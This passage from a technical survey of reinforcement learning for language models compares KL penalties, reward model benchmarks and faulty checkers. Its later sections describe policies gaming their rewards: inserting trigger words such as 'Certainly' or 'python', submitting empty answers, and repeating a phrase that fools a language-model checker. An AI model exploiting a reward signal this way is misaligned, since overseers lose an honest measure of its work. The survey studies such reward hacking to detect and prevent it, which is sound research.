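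Many recent recipes for reasoning models have no KL penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that at β = 0 the objective no longer refers to the starting model. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, drops the penalty because a model that learns long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. *MiMo* (2025) also drops it and reports no loss of stability. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls the omission common practice, lists GLM-4.5 and Dr GRPO as further examples, and says that it did not lead to overoptimization. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) left the penalty out because the policy and the reference policy did not fit together in the memory of two GPUs. By contrast, *iGRPO* (2026) keeps a penalty on every token, and *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO collapsed without one in small experiments with sparse rewards, although that penalty tied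 the policy to a recent version of itself and not to a fixed reference.

These successes are evidence that a KL penalty is often unnecessary when a checker supplies the reward, but they are much weaker evidence about reward models trained on human preferences. *DAPO* removed the penalty and also replaced the reward model with a rule that compares final answers, because reward models are prone to hacking. A team that removes the penalty but keeps its reward model loses a safeguard against that hacking.

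## Why a better reward model may not produce a better policy

In several experiments, reward models with very different benchmark scores produced almost equally good policies, so a team that picks the reward model with the fewest benchmark mistakes may not get a better policy. Masking is one possible reason, since the KL penalty or a short training run may have kept the policies from exploiting the worse reward models' errors. But the benchmarks may also measure the wrong property, or the tests of the finished policies may be too coarse to show a difference.

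### Scoring a reward model alone and in use

Most benchmarks test a reward model alone. Each prompt comes with one good response and one or more worse ones, and accuracy is the share of prompts on which the reward model scores the good response highest. Random scoring would be 50% accurate with two responses per prompt and 25% accurate with four. The benchmark's fixed responses form the reward model's audit distribution. In training, the reward model instead scores the policy's responses, which change as the policy learns to earn more reward. The responses the policy writes after this optimization form the policy-induced distribution.

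Researchers can also evaluate a reward model by measuring the quality of the responses it picks in best-of-n selection, or by using it to train a policy, usually with PPO, and testing that policy. Training a policy comes closest to what developers want to know, but it is slow. A single run in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), with a policy and a reward model of 13 billion parameters each, took three days on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

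### Nine reward models with nearly the same result

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models in all three ways. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most with one correct response and three wrong ones. Scoring an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes about eight minutes. The prompts cover factual accuracy, following exact instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. About 70% are previously unreleased questions from real users. Many older benchmarks reuse prompts from the tests later used on the finished policy, which can inflate the correlation between the benchmark scores and the policy's test scores.

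For best-of-n selection, the researchers drew 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated with the quality of the selected responses at 0.87.

They then trained the same model with PPO at β = 0.05, using 17 of the reward models. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. The table gives the range of scores in each group, using the best checkpoint of each PPO policy.

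| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | PPO policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same lineage, deliberately reversed preference labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same lineage, different training prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

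Eight of the nine matched reward models scored between 55.5 and 68.5 on the benchmark, and the ninth scored 49.8. The policies trained with all nine finished within 1.2 points of each other, and the best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score. The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result in this group is about −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models.

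PPO revealed severe faults in the reward model. A reward model that scored 22.1 on the benchmark, slightly worse than chance, left the policy's performance unchanged, and one that scored 6.1 lowered it by 16 points. More accurate reward models produced better policies up to a benchmark score of about 50, but not beyond it.

The reward models trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did best on the benchmark and in best-of-16 selection, yet the policies trained with them barely improved on the starting model. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct shares a base model with Tulu 3 but went through different post-training. Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with β = 0.0325 and found the same gap. They also found that reward models slightly favor text from their own base model, though they did not show that this preference caused the poor results. They advise copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward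 model and applying it to one's own model, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

Ivison and colleagues had found a similar plateau a year earlier. Their four reward models scored between 61.0 and 79.8 on the original RewardBench, which uses pairs of responses. The policies trained against them with PPO averaged between 61.6 and 62.8 on 11 tests, up from 56.8 before PPO. The reward model with the highest benchmark score produced the weakest policy. In *It Takes Two* (2024), Lu, Shen and colleagues trained ten reward models and ten starting policies on different amounts of data from the question-and-answer network StackExchange, then tried the combinations. Better reward models produced better finished policies up to a certain quality, after which the policies stopped improving.

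### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations make different predictions about what happens when researchers change β, the length of training or the final test.

| Explanation | Lower β | Longer training | Different final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularization or short training hides real differences | The policies spread out, and those with more accurate reward models do better | Same as for lower β | The existing policies still look alike |
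| Benchmark accuracy measures the wrong property | The policies may spread out, but not in the order of the benchmark scores | Same as for lower β | Any differences still don't follow the benchmark scores |
| The final test is too coarse | The old test still shows little | The old test still shows little | A finer test separates the existing policies |

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. For example, a reward model might have errors that accuracy doesn't measure, a KL penalty might suppress most of their effect, and an average over many tests might hide the rest.

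### Lowering the penalty

The most direct test of masking is in an appendix to the study by Ivison and colleagues. They compared two reward models trained on the same preference data, one with 13 billion parameters and a RewardBench score of 61.0, the other with 70 billion and a score of 73.6. In the main experiment, the policies trained with them averaged 62.2 and 62.8. When the researchers weakened the penalty by lowering β, the average for the smaller model's policy fell sharply, while the larger model's held up much better. This change made a barely visible difference obvious, which is the pattern the four-cell comparison is designed to detect.

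The main experiment also used different penalties, with β = 0.05 for the smaller reward models and 0.0325 for the larger ones. Tuning β separately for each reward model is sensible, but it gives the weaker reward model a stronger safeguard, which narrows the gap between the finished policies. However, two reward models are a small sample, and the larger one is not simply a corrected copy of the smaller.

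In the results from Malik and colleagues, the KL penalty at β = 0.05 did not hide the mismatch between lineages or the reversed labels, so the choice of reward model still mattered at that setting. It is unclear whether the penalty hid differences among the nine matched reward models, because the researchers reported the rerun at lower β only for the mismatched ones. Best-of-16 selection also keeps responses within about 1.8 nats of the original model, yet it separated the nine matched models by 5.8 points, so a small KL doesn't always hide differences between reward models.

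In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) removed the penalty by setting β = 0. They trained ten reward models on preference data with different shares of the labels reversed. They used each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they trained one policy on the proxy and another on the true reward, then compared how much true reward each policy had gained. The shortfall of the policy trained on the proxy is its policy regret.

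More accurate proxy reward models generally led to less regret, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for PPO. But proxies with similar accuracy often led to very different regret. A KL penalty can explain why different reward models produce similar policies, but it can't explain these differences in regret when there is no penalty. So masking by the KL penalty can't be the only reason a better reward model may not produce a better policy.

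More recently, *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that write a rationale before choosing between two responses. Their accuracies were 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2 and nearly equal on two other benchmarks. The researchers used each one to train the same policy with the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving and the other collapsed.

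The reward model behind the collapse was more often right for the wrong reasons. On RewardBench 2, 36.7% of its correct choices had an unsound rationale, compared with 20.1% for the other reward model. Google's Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference rationales and judged whether the reward models' rationales matched them, so these percentages depend on a single model's judgment. In one of the paper's examples, someone's presentation went badly and a reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but only because it has bullet points. A policy trained with that reward model could learn to add bullet points without becoming more sympathetic.

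### Training for longer

Short training can hide an error even without a KL penalty. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove this for a simplified policy that gets exact gradients instead of estimates from samples. Suppose a reward model is wrong only about responses that are rare at the start. Training with it for time T gives almost the same policy as training with the true reward, to within a total variation distance of ε, if the combined starting probability of those responses is at most

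2ε / (Δ · exp(10B²T)).

Here Δ is the largest error and B is the largest size of the features that describe a response. With B = 1, each additional unit of training time makes the permitted probability about 22,000 times smaller, so the guarantee soon stops applying as training gets longer. Training past this limit may still be harmless, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Ivison and colleagues extended one run with the larger reward model to three passes over the training prompts. Scores on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers, kept rising. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, peaked after half a pass, and scores on grade-school math peaked after one. The best stopping point therefore depended on the test. Because the experiment used only one reward model, it doesn't show whether longer training reveals differences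 between good and bad reward models.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on that question. In runs of six passes, training on some imperfect reward models raised the true reward faster over the first couple of passes than training on the true reward itself. With enough further training, the true reward leveled off sooner under those models and sometimes fell. So the ranking of reward models can depend on when training stops. Choosing each policy's best checkpoint, as Malik and colleagues did, leaves out any damage that appears after that checkpoint.

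### What accuracy leaves out

An accurate reward model can be a slow teacher because accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them. In the simplest kind of policy, each response has its own adjustable number, or logit, which controls its probability. Leaving out the KL penalty, the gradient for the logit of response y is

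π(y) · (r(y) − average reward).

Suppose a policy gives a good, a mediocre and a bad answer equally often. Reward model A scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. It ranks every pair correctly, but the good answer scores only 0.01 above average. Reward model B scores them 1, 0 and 0.1. It ranks one of the three pairs incorrectly, but the good answer scores 0.63 above average, so the good answer's logit initially rises 63 times as fast.

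Razin and colleagues measure this spread with the reward variance, the average squared distance between a response's reward and the policy's average reward on that prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower limit is ten times higher.

Multiplying all of A's scores by 50 would solve the problem in the example. But a reward model can separate responses well in general and still give nearly equal scores to those a particular policy writes. The same reward model can therefore train one policy quickly and another slowly. The effect of a penalty depends on the ratio of reward to β, so a small spread in scores among likely responses also acts like a strong penalty.

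To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models for a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. The share of the training pairs that came from the policy's own responses ranged from none to all. They also built a reward model with perfect accuracy but low variance by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order. After putting all the rewards on a common scale, they measured these values:

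| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on a fixed dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones did. After one pass over the prompts, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for reward variance and −0.51 for accuracy on the fixed dataset. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial reward model, and the researchers note that the relationship can change with the selection of reward models. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. High variance alone isn't enough, because a reward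 model can spread its scores widely but in the wrong order. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own reward but not the largest gain in true reward.

This helps explain why benchmark scores predict best-of-n results better than PPO results. Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always best for it. It also leaves the underlying model unchanged, so the reward model never scores responses from a policy that has learned to exploit it.

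Accuracy also counts every error equally. Shang and colleagues show that some errors barely affect training and others help. If a policy often writes mediocre answers and rarely writes excellent ones, rewarding the mediocre answers can lead it to write more of them and stall its progress for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives mediocre answers a low score can then speed up learning. The researchers adjusted accuracy to account for how much harm each error does. The adjusted measures usually predicted RLHF results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was still weak in some cases.

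A benchmark can also test a reward model on responses unlike those the policy produces. Lu and colleagues asked people to choose between responses from two of their policies. Their best reward model did well on a standard preference test, but it disagreed with these choices about 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of this disagreement may be noise, since people also disagree with one another about similar answers. But leaving out the prompts that caused disagreement improved the trained policy, which suggests that the errors mattered.

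Taking the benchmark's responses from the policy's starting model doesn't reliably solve this problem. When Wen and colleagues tried it, the rank correlation with regret rose only from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO and fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n selection. A policy may write quite differently after training, so its early responses are not a sample of the policy-induced distribution.

Wen and colleagues also calculated how much accuracy would reveal if a reward model's score were the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Their equations reduce to

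d = sin²(π(a − ½)),

where a is the accuracy on pairs and d is the share of a gain in the score that reflects a gain in true reward. At 60% accuracy only about 10% of the gain would be real, at 75% half of it, and at 90% about nine tenths. Accuracy would then settle the matter. In their best-of-n experiments, however, some reward models fell well off this curve. With one choice of true reward, stronger selection did almost no damage, while with another it eventually lowered the true reward for nearly every proxy, even at similar accuracies.

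### Using a finer final test

Averages over many tests can hide real differences between policies. In the comparison by Ivison and colleagues, the four policies' average scores were within 1.2 points of each other, but their scores on grade-school mathematics ranged from 51.0% to 58.0%. That test makes up one-twelfth of the average, so a 5-point gain on it raises the average by only about 0.4 points. The researchers also list averages of 62.2 and 61.7 for what they describe as the same setup, which suggests that chance alone can produce a 0.5-point difference.

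*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 72-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on a mathematics competition by about 3%, but results on programming tests differed by less than 1%. The smaller reward model also led the policy to write longer answers, a difference that programming tests wouldn't detect.

Even on the finer tests, the policies' scores did not follow the order of their reward models' benchmark scores. In the study by Ivison and colleagues, the policy with the best mathematics score came from the reward model that ranked third of four on RewardBench. A coarse final test can therefore explain why the averages looked similar, but not why RewardBench did not rank the best reward model first.

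Human judges gave a similar result. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations, used nine leading reward models to label training data for the same language model. The model was trained on each set of labels with DPO, which learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, rather than with PPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies. The policies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, with a margin of error of about 10 points, so the votes separated the best from the worst. On the usual Elo scale, that 44-point gap means the best policy would beat the worst about 56% of the time.

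Among these nine reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce policies that people rated lower. The largest, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated policy. The researchers had chosen models that already did well on RewardBench, so the scores fell in a narrow range, which makes any correlation unreliable. Developers may also have tuned their reward models to this benchmark, as Malik and colleagues suspect.

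Accuracy on a new set of human preferences predicted the ratings much better, with a correlation of 0.77, and a reward model's scores in its weakest categories were better predictors than its average score. But Frick and colleagues compared many measures on only nine policies, so the best measure's result may partly reflect chance. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also reports that its benchmark predicts best-of-n and PPO results better than other benchmarks do. If a different benchmark can predict how well policies perform when an older one could not, the older benchmark was at least part of the problem.

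None of these studies varied β, training length and the final test together for a large set of matched reward models. The nine reward models from Malik and colleagues would be a good place to start. Training against each one with three values of β and three random seeds would take 81 runs, and testing several checkpoints from each run would show the effect of training length without more runs.

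## When training tolerates a faulty checker

Checkers are easier to study than reward models because researchers can take an accurate one, add errors at a known rate, and measure their effect on the policy. In one experiment, a policy learned almost as well with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions. In another, an error that at first affected only some responses destroyed the policy. The outcome depends mainly on whether the policy can learn to trigger the error.

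### How errors weaken the learning signal

A checker's false positive rate, ρ+, is the probability that it rewards a wrong answer. Its false negative rate, ρ−, is the probability that it rejects a correct one. Both vary widely in practice. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites measurements on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones.

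Suppose first that an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. A correct answer then earns 1 − ρ− on average, and a wrong one earns ρ+. The gap between them is

J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−,

which statisticians call Youden's index. It equals 1 for an accurate checker. GRPO and its variants subtract the group's average reward, which is about ρ+ + Jp if the policy is right with probability p. That leaves

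correct answers: (1 − ρ−) − (ρ+ + Jp) = J(1 − p)

wrong answers: ρ+ − (ρ+ + Jp) = −Jp.

An accurate checker would leave 1 − p and −p. The errors therefore multiply the learning signal by J.

For example, if ρ+ = 0.2 and ρ− = 0.3, then J = 0.5. A policy that is right 40% of the time earns an average reward of 0.4. Correct answers earn 0.7, or 0.3 above average, and wrong answers earn 0.2, or 0.2 below. With an accurate checker, these differences would be 0.6 and 0.4, so the policy learns half as fast, but still in the right direction. At J = 0 it would learn nothing on average, and below zero it would learn to give wrong answers. *Rate or Fate?*, by Rad, Filom and colleagues, studies when noise only slows learning and when it reverses it, using a model in which different ways of reasoning compete during training.

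GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) shows that this multiplies the signal by a further factor, the standard deviation with an accurate checker divided by the one with the noisy checker. In the example, the two standard deviations are equal when the policy is right 40% of the time. If the policy is right only 5% of the time, the signal falls to about 26% of its normal strength, and if it is right 95% of the time, the signal falls to about 23%. Random errors therefore weaken the signal the most on very hard and very easy problems.

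El Mansouri and colleagues tested these same error rates on grade-school mathematics, using a variant of GRPO that skips the division. After ten passes over the training data, Qwen3-0.6B reached 65.9%, compared with 74.3% with an accurate checker, and Llama-3.2-1B reached 53.0% instead of 65.7%. The limited training time and the lack of ratio clipping are more likely causes than the KL penalty (β = 0.01). Halving the signal acts like doubling that penalty, but in the idealized formula the odds of a correct answer would still grow by a factor of e⁵⁰, so the penalty can't explain such large losses.

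### Ratio clipping as a safeguard

Ratio clipping is a standard part of PPO and GRPO. For each token, training computes the ratio of its probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that wrote the response. When the ratio leaves a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction the reward favors, the token stops contributing to the update. Clipping was designed to keep training stable, but it also limits how much a wrong reward can change the policy in one step.

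El Mansouri and colleagues had left clipping out of their main experiments. They then trained Llama-3.2-1B for 50 steps with several clipping ranges. They also tested a correction that subtracts ρ+ from each reward and divides by J, which restores the average reward to its true value if the error rates are known. Each cell shows the accuracy without and with this correction:

| Clipping range | ρ+ = 0.1, ρ− = 0.2 | ρ+ = 0.2, ρ− = 0.3 | ρ+ = 0.3, ρ− = 0.4 |
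|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% → 58.0% | 47.0% → 52.8% | 41.8% → 47.4% |
| 0.8 to 1.2 (PPO) | 57.0% → 61.0% | 53.8% → 58.8% | 48.5% → 56.2% |
| 0.8 to 1.28 (DAPO) | 57.4% → 59.6% | 52.8% → 57.8% | 47.8% → 54.8% |
| 0.9 to 1.15 (tight) | 50.3% → 51.4% | 43.6% → 44.4% | 34.4% → 33.1% |

Restoring ordinary clipping raised the uncorrected results by about 6 points, although the checker was as faulty as before. Clipping, a stabilizer, appears to have made up for the bad rewards, but the researchers did not compare runs with and without clipping using an accurate checker, where it might also have added 6 points.

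The correction can roughly stand in for an accurate checker in the four-cell comparison. At the lowest error rates, it added 6.7 points without clipping but only 2.2 with the DAPO clipping range, so clipping hid about two thirds of the correction's benefit. At the highest error rates, it added 5.6 points without clipping and 7.0 with it, so clipping hid none of the benefit. These results are evidence only that clipping partly masks small errors, and they come from one small model and very short runs.

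With tight clipping, the correction made almost no difference at any error rate. But these policies did worse than the ones without clipping, probably because they could hardly learn from any reward, good or bad. A developer who looked only at the results for tight clipping might wrongly conclude that the checker's errors don't matter.

### Reversed rewards on 40% of the questions

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested how well training tolerates wrong rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems, without a KL penalty. For a random share of the questions, they reversed the reward for every response, so wrong answers earned 1 and correct answers earned 0. With 40% of questions reversed, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards.

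Here both error rates are 0.4, so J = 0.2. Of every 100 questions, 60 push the policy the right way and 40 push it the wrong way, leaving a net 20 in the right direction. When both error rates are 0.5, the pushes cancel out, and training failed there, as the formula predicts.

The formula failed for Llama-3.1-8B. The model fell to 0% on MATH-500 with rewards reversed on only 30% of questions, although J was 0.4, twice as high as in the successful Qwen run. Lv and colleagues attribute this to Llama's weaker reasoning ability, since it also did much worse with correct rewards. J measures only the average push, not whether a policy can withstand the individual pushes in the wrong direction.

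The researchers suspected that wrong answers still contain useful reasoning, so rewarding them does little harm. To test this, they stopped checking answers and instead rewarded phrases such as "First, I need to". Qwen2.5-7B still reached 70.21% accuracy. Its accuracy later declined, and by then it often kept reconsidering a correct solution until it ran out of space for the final answer. The experiment supports their explanation, but it also makes the 72.02% weaker evidence of robustness to a faulty checker, because a reward that ignores correctness produced almost the same peak.

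### The dispute over random rewards

Shao and colleagues went further in *Spurious Rewards*. According to Gupta and Joshi, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A reward decided by a coin toss has J = 0, so the model should learn nothing from it. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition. Researchers have proposed three explanations.

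Shao and colleagues point to ratio clipping. With an upper limit of 1.2, one update can raise a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.6, but only from 0.01 to 0.012. Clipping therefore allows larger increases in probability for tokens that are already likely. Random rewards might then reinforce the model's existing habits, including Qwen2.5-Math's useful habit of reasoning in the style of computer code.

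Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, tested this by turning clipping off. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often still improved with random rewards, while runs with clipping sometimes got worse. Clipping also affected no more than 0.2% of tokens. They calculate that the unclipped part of an update is at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. That calculation is less convincing than the runs, because the random effects in the unclipped part cancel out over many updates, while even a small bias from clipping can add up.

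Another explanation is that the model had seen the benchmark before. In a test reported by Gupta and Joshi, Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B only 3.8%. On a new benchmark that the models could not have memorized, only correct rewards produced stable gains. If training on random rewards makes a model more likely to recall memorized solutions, its score can rise without its reasoning improving. This would also explain why the gains faded on AIME 2025.

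Chen and colleagues argue that contamination can't fully explain the gains. They found similar gains in a Llama model that had learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, but not in the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also have seen the benchmark. This comparison doesn't rule contamination out, because they describe both the Llama model's base and its teacher as contaminated on MATH-500. A small model may also be worse at recalling what it has seen.

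Chen and colleagues attribute strong models' gains from random rewards to the fact that these models already answer most questions correctly. They calculate that when n of a group's G responses are correct, random rewards remove an expected n(G − n)/G of the total advantage that the correct responses should receive. For a group of 16, the loss is 4 if half the responses are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. Consistent with this, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved little when they trained it on harder competition problems, while two stronger models made early gains.

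The calculation explains why strong models are more stable, but not why they improve. The advantage that correct responses should receive is also n(G − n)/G, so the expected loss is always the whole signal, which is the J = 0 result again. The formula also gives the same loss for 2 correct responses as for 14, so a very weak model should be as stable as a very strong one.

Gupta and Joshi, who searched for studies published up to September 2026, consider the question open because the experiments used different models, prompts and clipping settings. Chen and colleagues also mention a fourth group, who attribute the reported gains to details of the algorithms and evaluations and found that random rewards can make a model worse. The evidence for contamination seems strongest for the original result, since contamination accounts for the difference between old and new benchmarks, but it doesn't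 fully explain the gains in other models.

A completely uninformative reward produced almost three quarters of the normal gain on a standard benchmark. Under all three explanations, a developer can't use that benchmark with that model to tell whether the checker works. The problem is mostly an inadequate test, since no safeguard was correcting the rewards.

Clipping did stabilize training in one of these experiments. Without it, the distilled Llama model gained 11 points from random rewards in its first 100 steps, reaching 76.6%. About 50 steps later, its gradients exploded and its accuracy dropped sharply. With clipping, the model improved without such a collapse. Chen and colleagues show no unclipped run with correct rewards, so the random rewards may not have caused the explosion.

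### Errors that a policy can trigger

Random errors can't teach a policy to exploit the checker, because the same wrong answer is rewarded one time and not the next. Real checkers, however, often make the same mistake every time. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task where a program can always determine the right answer. They then added errors to this accurate checker, which let them track both the reward and the true accuracy during training.

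These are the results for Qwen, which had an accuracy of 20.6% before training:

| Error added to the checker | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
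| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% |

The error of rejecting one format hardly mattered, because the policy could easily learn to avoid that format. The three exploitable errors did much more damage than accepting half of all wrong answers at random.

The checker's average error rate at the start of training gives little warning that it will fail later. Suppose 5% of a policy's responses contain a trigger word. The checker then accepts about 5% of wrong answers, and J is 0.95, which looks excellent. But every response with the word earns the full reward, so the word becomes more common. Once all responses contain it, the checker accepts everything, and J is 0.

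The two trigger words had different effects because the policy behaved differently when it used each one. With "Certainly", the policy put the word at the start of its usual, mostly correct solution, and its accuracy stopped improving once every response earned the maximum reward. With "python", the policy began to write code and then invented the output, so it unlearned arithmetic.

Egashira and colleagues measure this association with the conditional advantage, the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would have under an accurate checker. It is negative if those responses are worse than average. They trained 51 policies with different three-word triggers, including these four:

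| Trigger | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The last two triggers harm accuracy about equally, but only the more common one caused a collapse. The rarer one disappeared because correct answers without it spread first.

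A checker with a lower error rate can even produce worse policies. When the researchers accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, the checker made fewer mistakes at the start than when it accepted them on both sides, but the policies did worse. The one-sided error seems to have trained them to give answers that were too high or too low. When the "python" error occurred only half the time, a correct answer earned twice as much reward on average as a wrong answer with the trigger, and the policy learned almost normally without exploiting the error.

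One error can also hide another. In one experiment, the checker accepted any response containing "Certainly" but rejected everything in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, so it rarely wrote "Certainly", and its training was only delayed. OLMo collapsed under the same rules. If a developer had fixed the language error in the Qwen run, the policy would probably have returned to English and found the "Certainly" error.

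### Unit tests that accept wrong programs

These arithmetic errors were artificial. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied natural errors in MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each. Many wrong programs pass these tests, and a wrong program that passes once will pass every time. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks, rewarding it either for passing the original tests or for passing a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Each version had five runs of 400 steps, with no KL penalty.

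The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training. Zhang scored all the policies on new tasks with the larger test sets, and those trained on the original tests were only 0.20 points worse (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). Most of the extra reward therefore didn't reflect a measurable difference in ability.

The policies don't seem to have learned to exploit the weak tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger test sets stayed about the same during training, even when Zhang extended it to 800 steps. The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes. When a correct program and a wrong one both pass, they earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor the wrong one. The whole reward goes to wrong code only when all the passing programs in a group are wrong, which happened in about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program.

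The error was also smaller than it looked. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests but failed the larger test sets. About 48% were wrong, and the rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the additional tests.

The small gap on new tasks is still weak evidence that bad tests are harmless. Even the better-trained policies gained less than 3 points on new MBPP tasks, so there was little improvement for a faulty checker to undo. A larger model or a longer run could learn more from the reward, and a faulty checker could then reduce its gains by more.

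### Accurate checkers that fail in training

Like reward models, checkers can do well on a fixed set of answers and still fail in training, as Huang and colleagues showed in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025). On mathematics problems, rule-based checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected between 7% and 14% of correct ones because of differences in format. Language models used as checkers recognized more correct answers and were more accurate on the fixed set. But according to Egashira and colleagues' summary of the study, these models were easier to exploit and led to worse policies.

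According to Gupta and Joshi, one model that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned as a checker worked until about step 450, after which the reward no longer matched true accuracy. Checkers of this type write out an explanation before their verdict, and simple patterns could fool them in up to 77.9% of cases. Checkers that give a verdict directly were more robust.

Other policies learned even simpler tricks. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of the responses became the phrase "Thought Process:", because the checker tended to accept it. In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers. A normal test set contains few empty answers, so a checker that accepts them can still score highly on it.

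Ranking checkers by J measured on a fixed set can also give the wrong order. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of two reward models used as checkers. AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones, so its J was 0.59. The other model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers and rejected 32.4% of correct ones, so its J was 0.46. Yet the policies trained with the second model did better, reaching 64.0% against 52.5% for Llama-3.2-1B and 72.6% against 70.9% for Qwen3-0.6B. The researchers made the wrong answers for the estimate by altering numbers in correct ones, and a policy's own mistakes may look quite different.

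Static tests are still useful for ruling out very bad checkers. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, checkers with at most 81% accuracy made a policy worse, while those with at least 92% improved it. Static tests can also work well when the policy's mistakes don't change much. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured how often wrong ones passed. That rate predicted which tasks would reward wrong programs later, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

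### Masked errors and harmless ones

When training with a faulty checker ends in a good result, the checker's errors may be harmless, or something may be limiting their effect. Egashira and colleagues give an example of each.

Training with the checker that accepts "python" did not harm Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. This model never wrote the word during training, so it needed no safeguard and learned as if the checker were accurate. The error is harmless only for this model, since the same checker ruined Qwen3-1.7B.

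In the masked case, the researchers used the accurate checker in one of every ten steps and a faulty one in the rest. When the faulty checker made errors such as accepting "Certainly", this mostly restored the policy's final accuracy. But the policy kept using the trigger, and by the end the faulty checker accepted nearly every wrong answer. Almost all the useful learning came from the accurate checker. A developer who saw only the final accuracy might remove that checker to save money, and the next policy would stop improving much earlier. When the trigger was "python", the researchers had to use the accurate checker every second step, instead of every tenth, to prevent a collapse.

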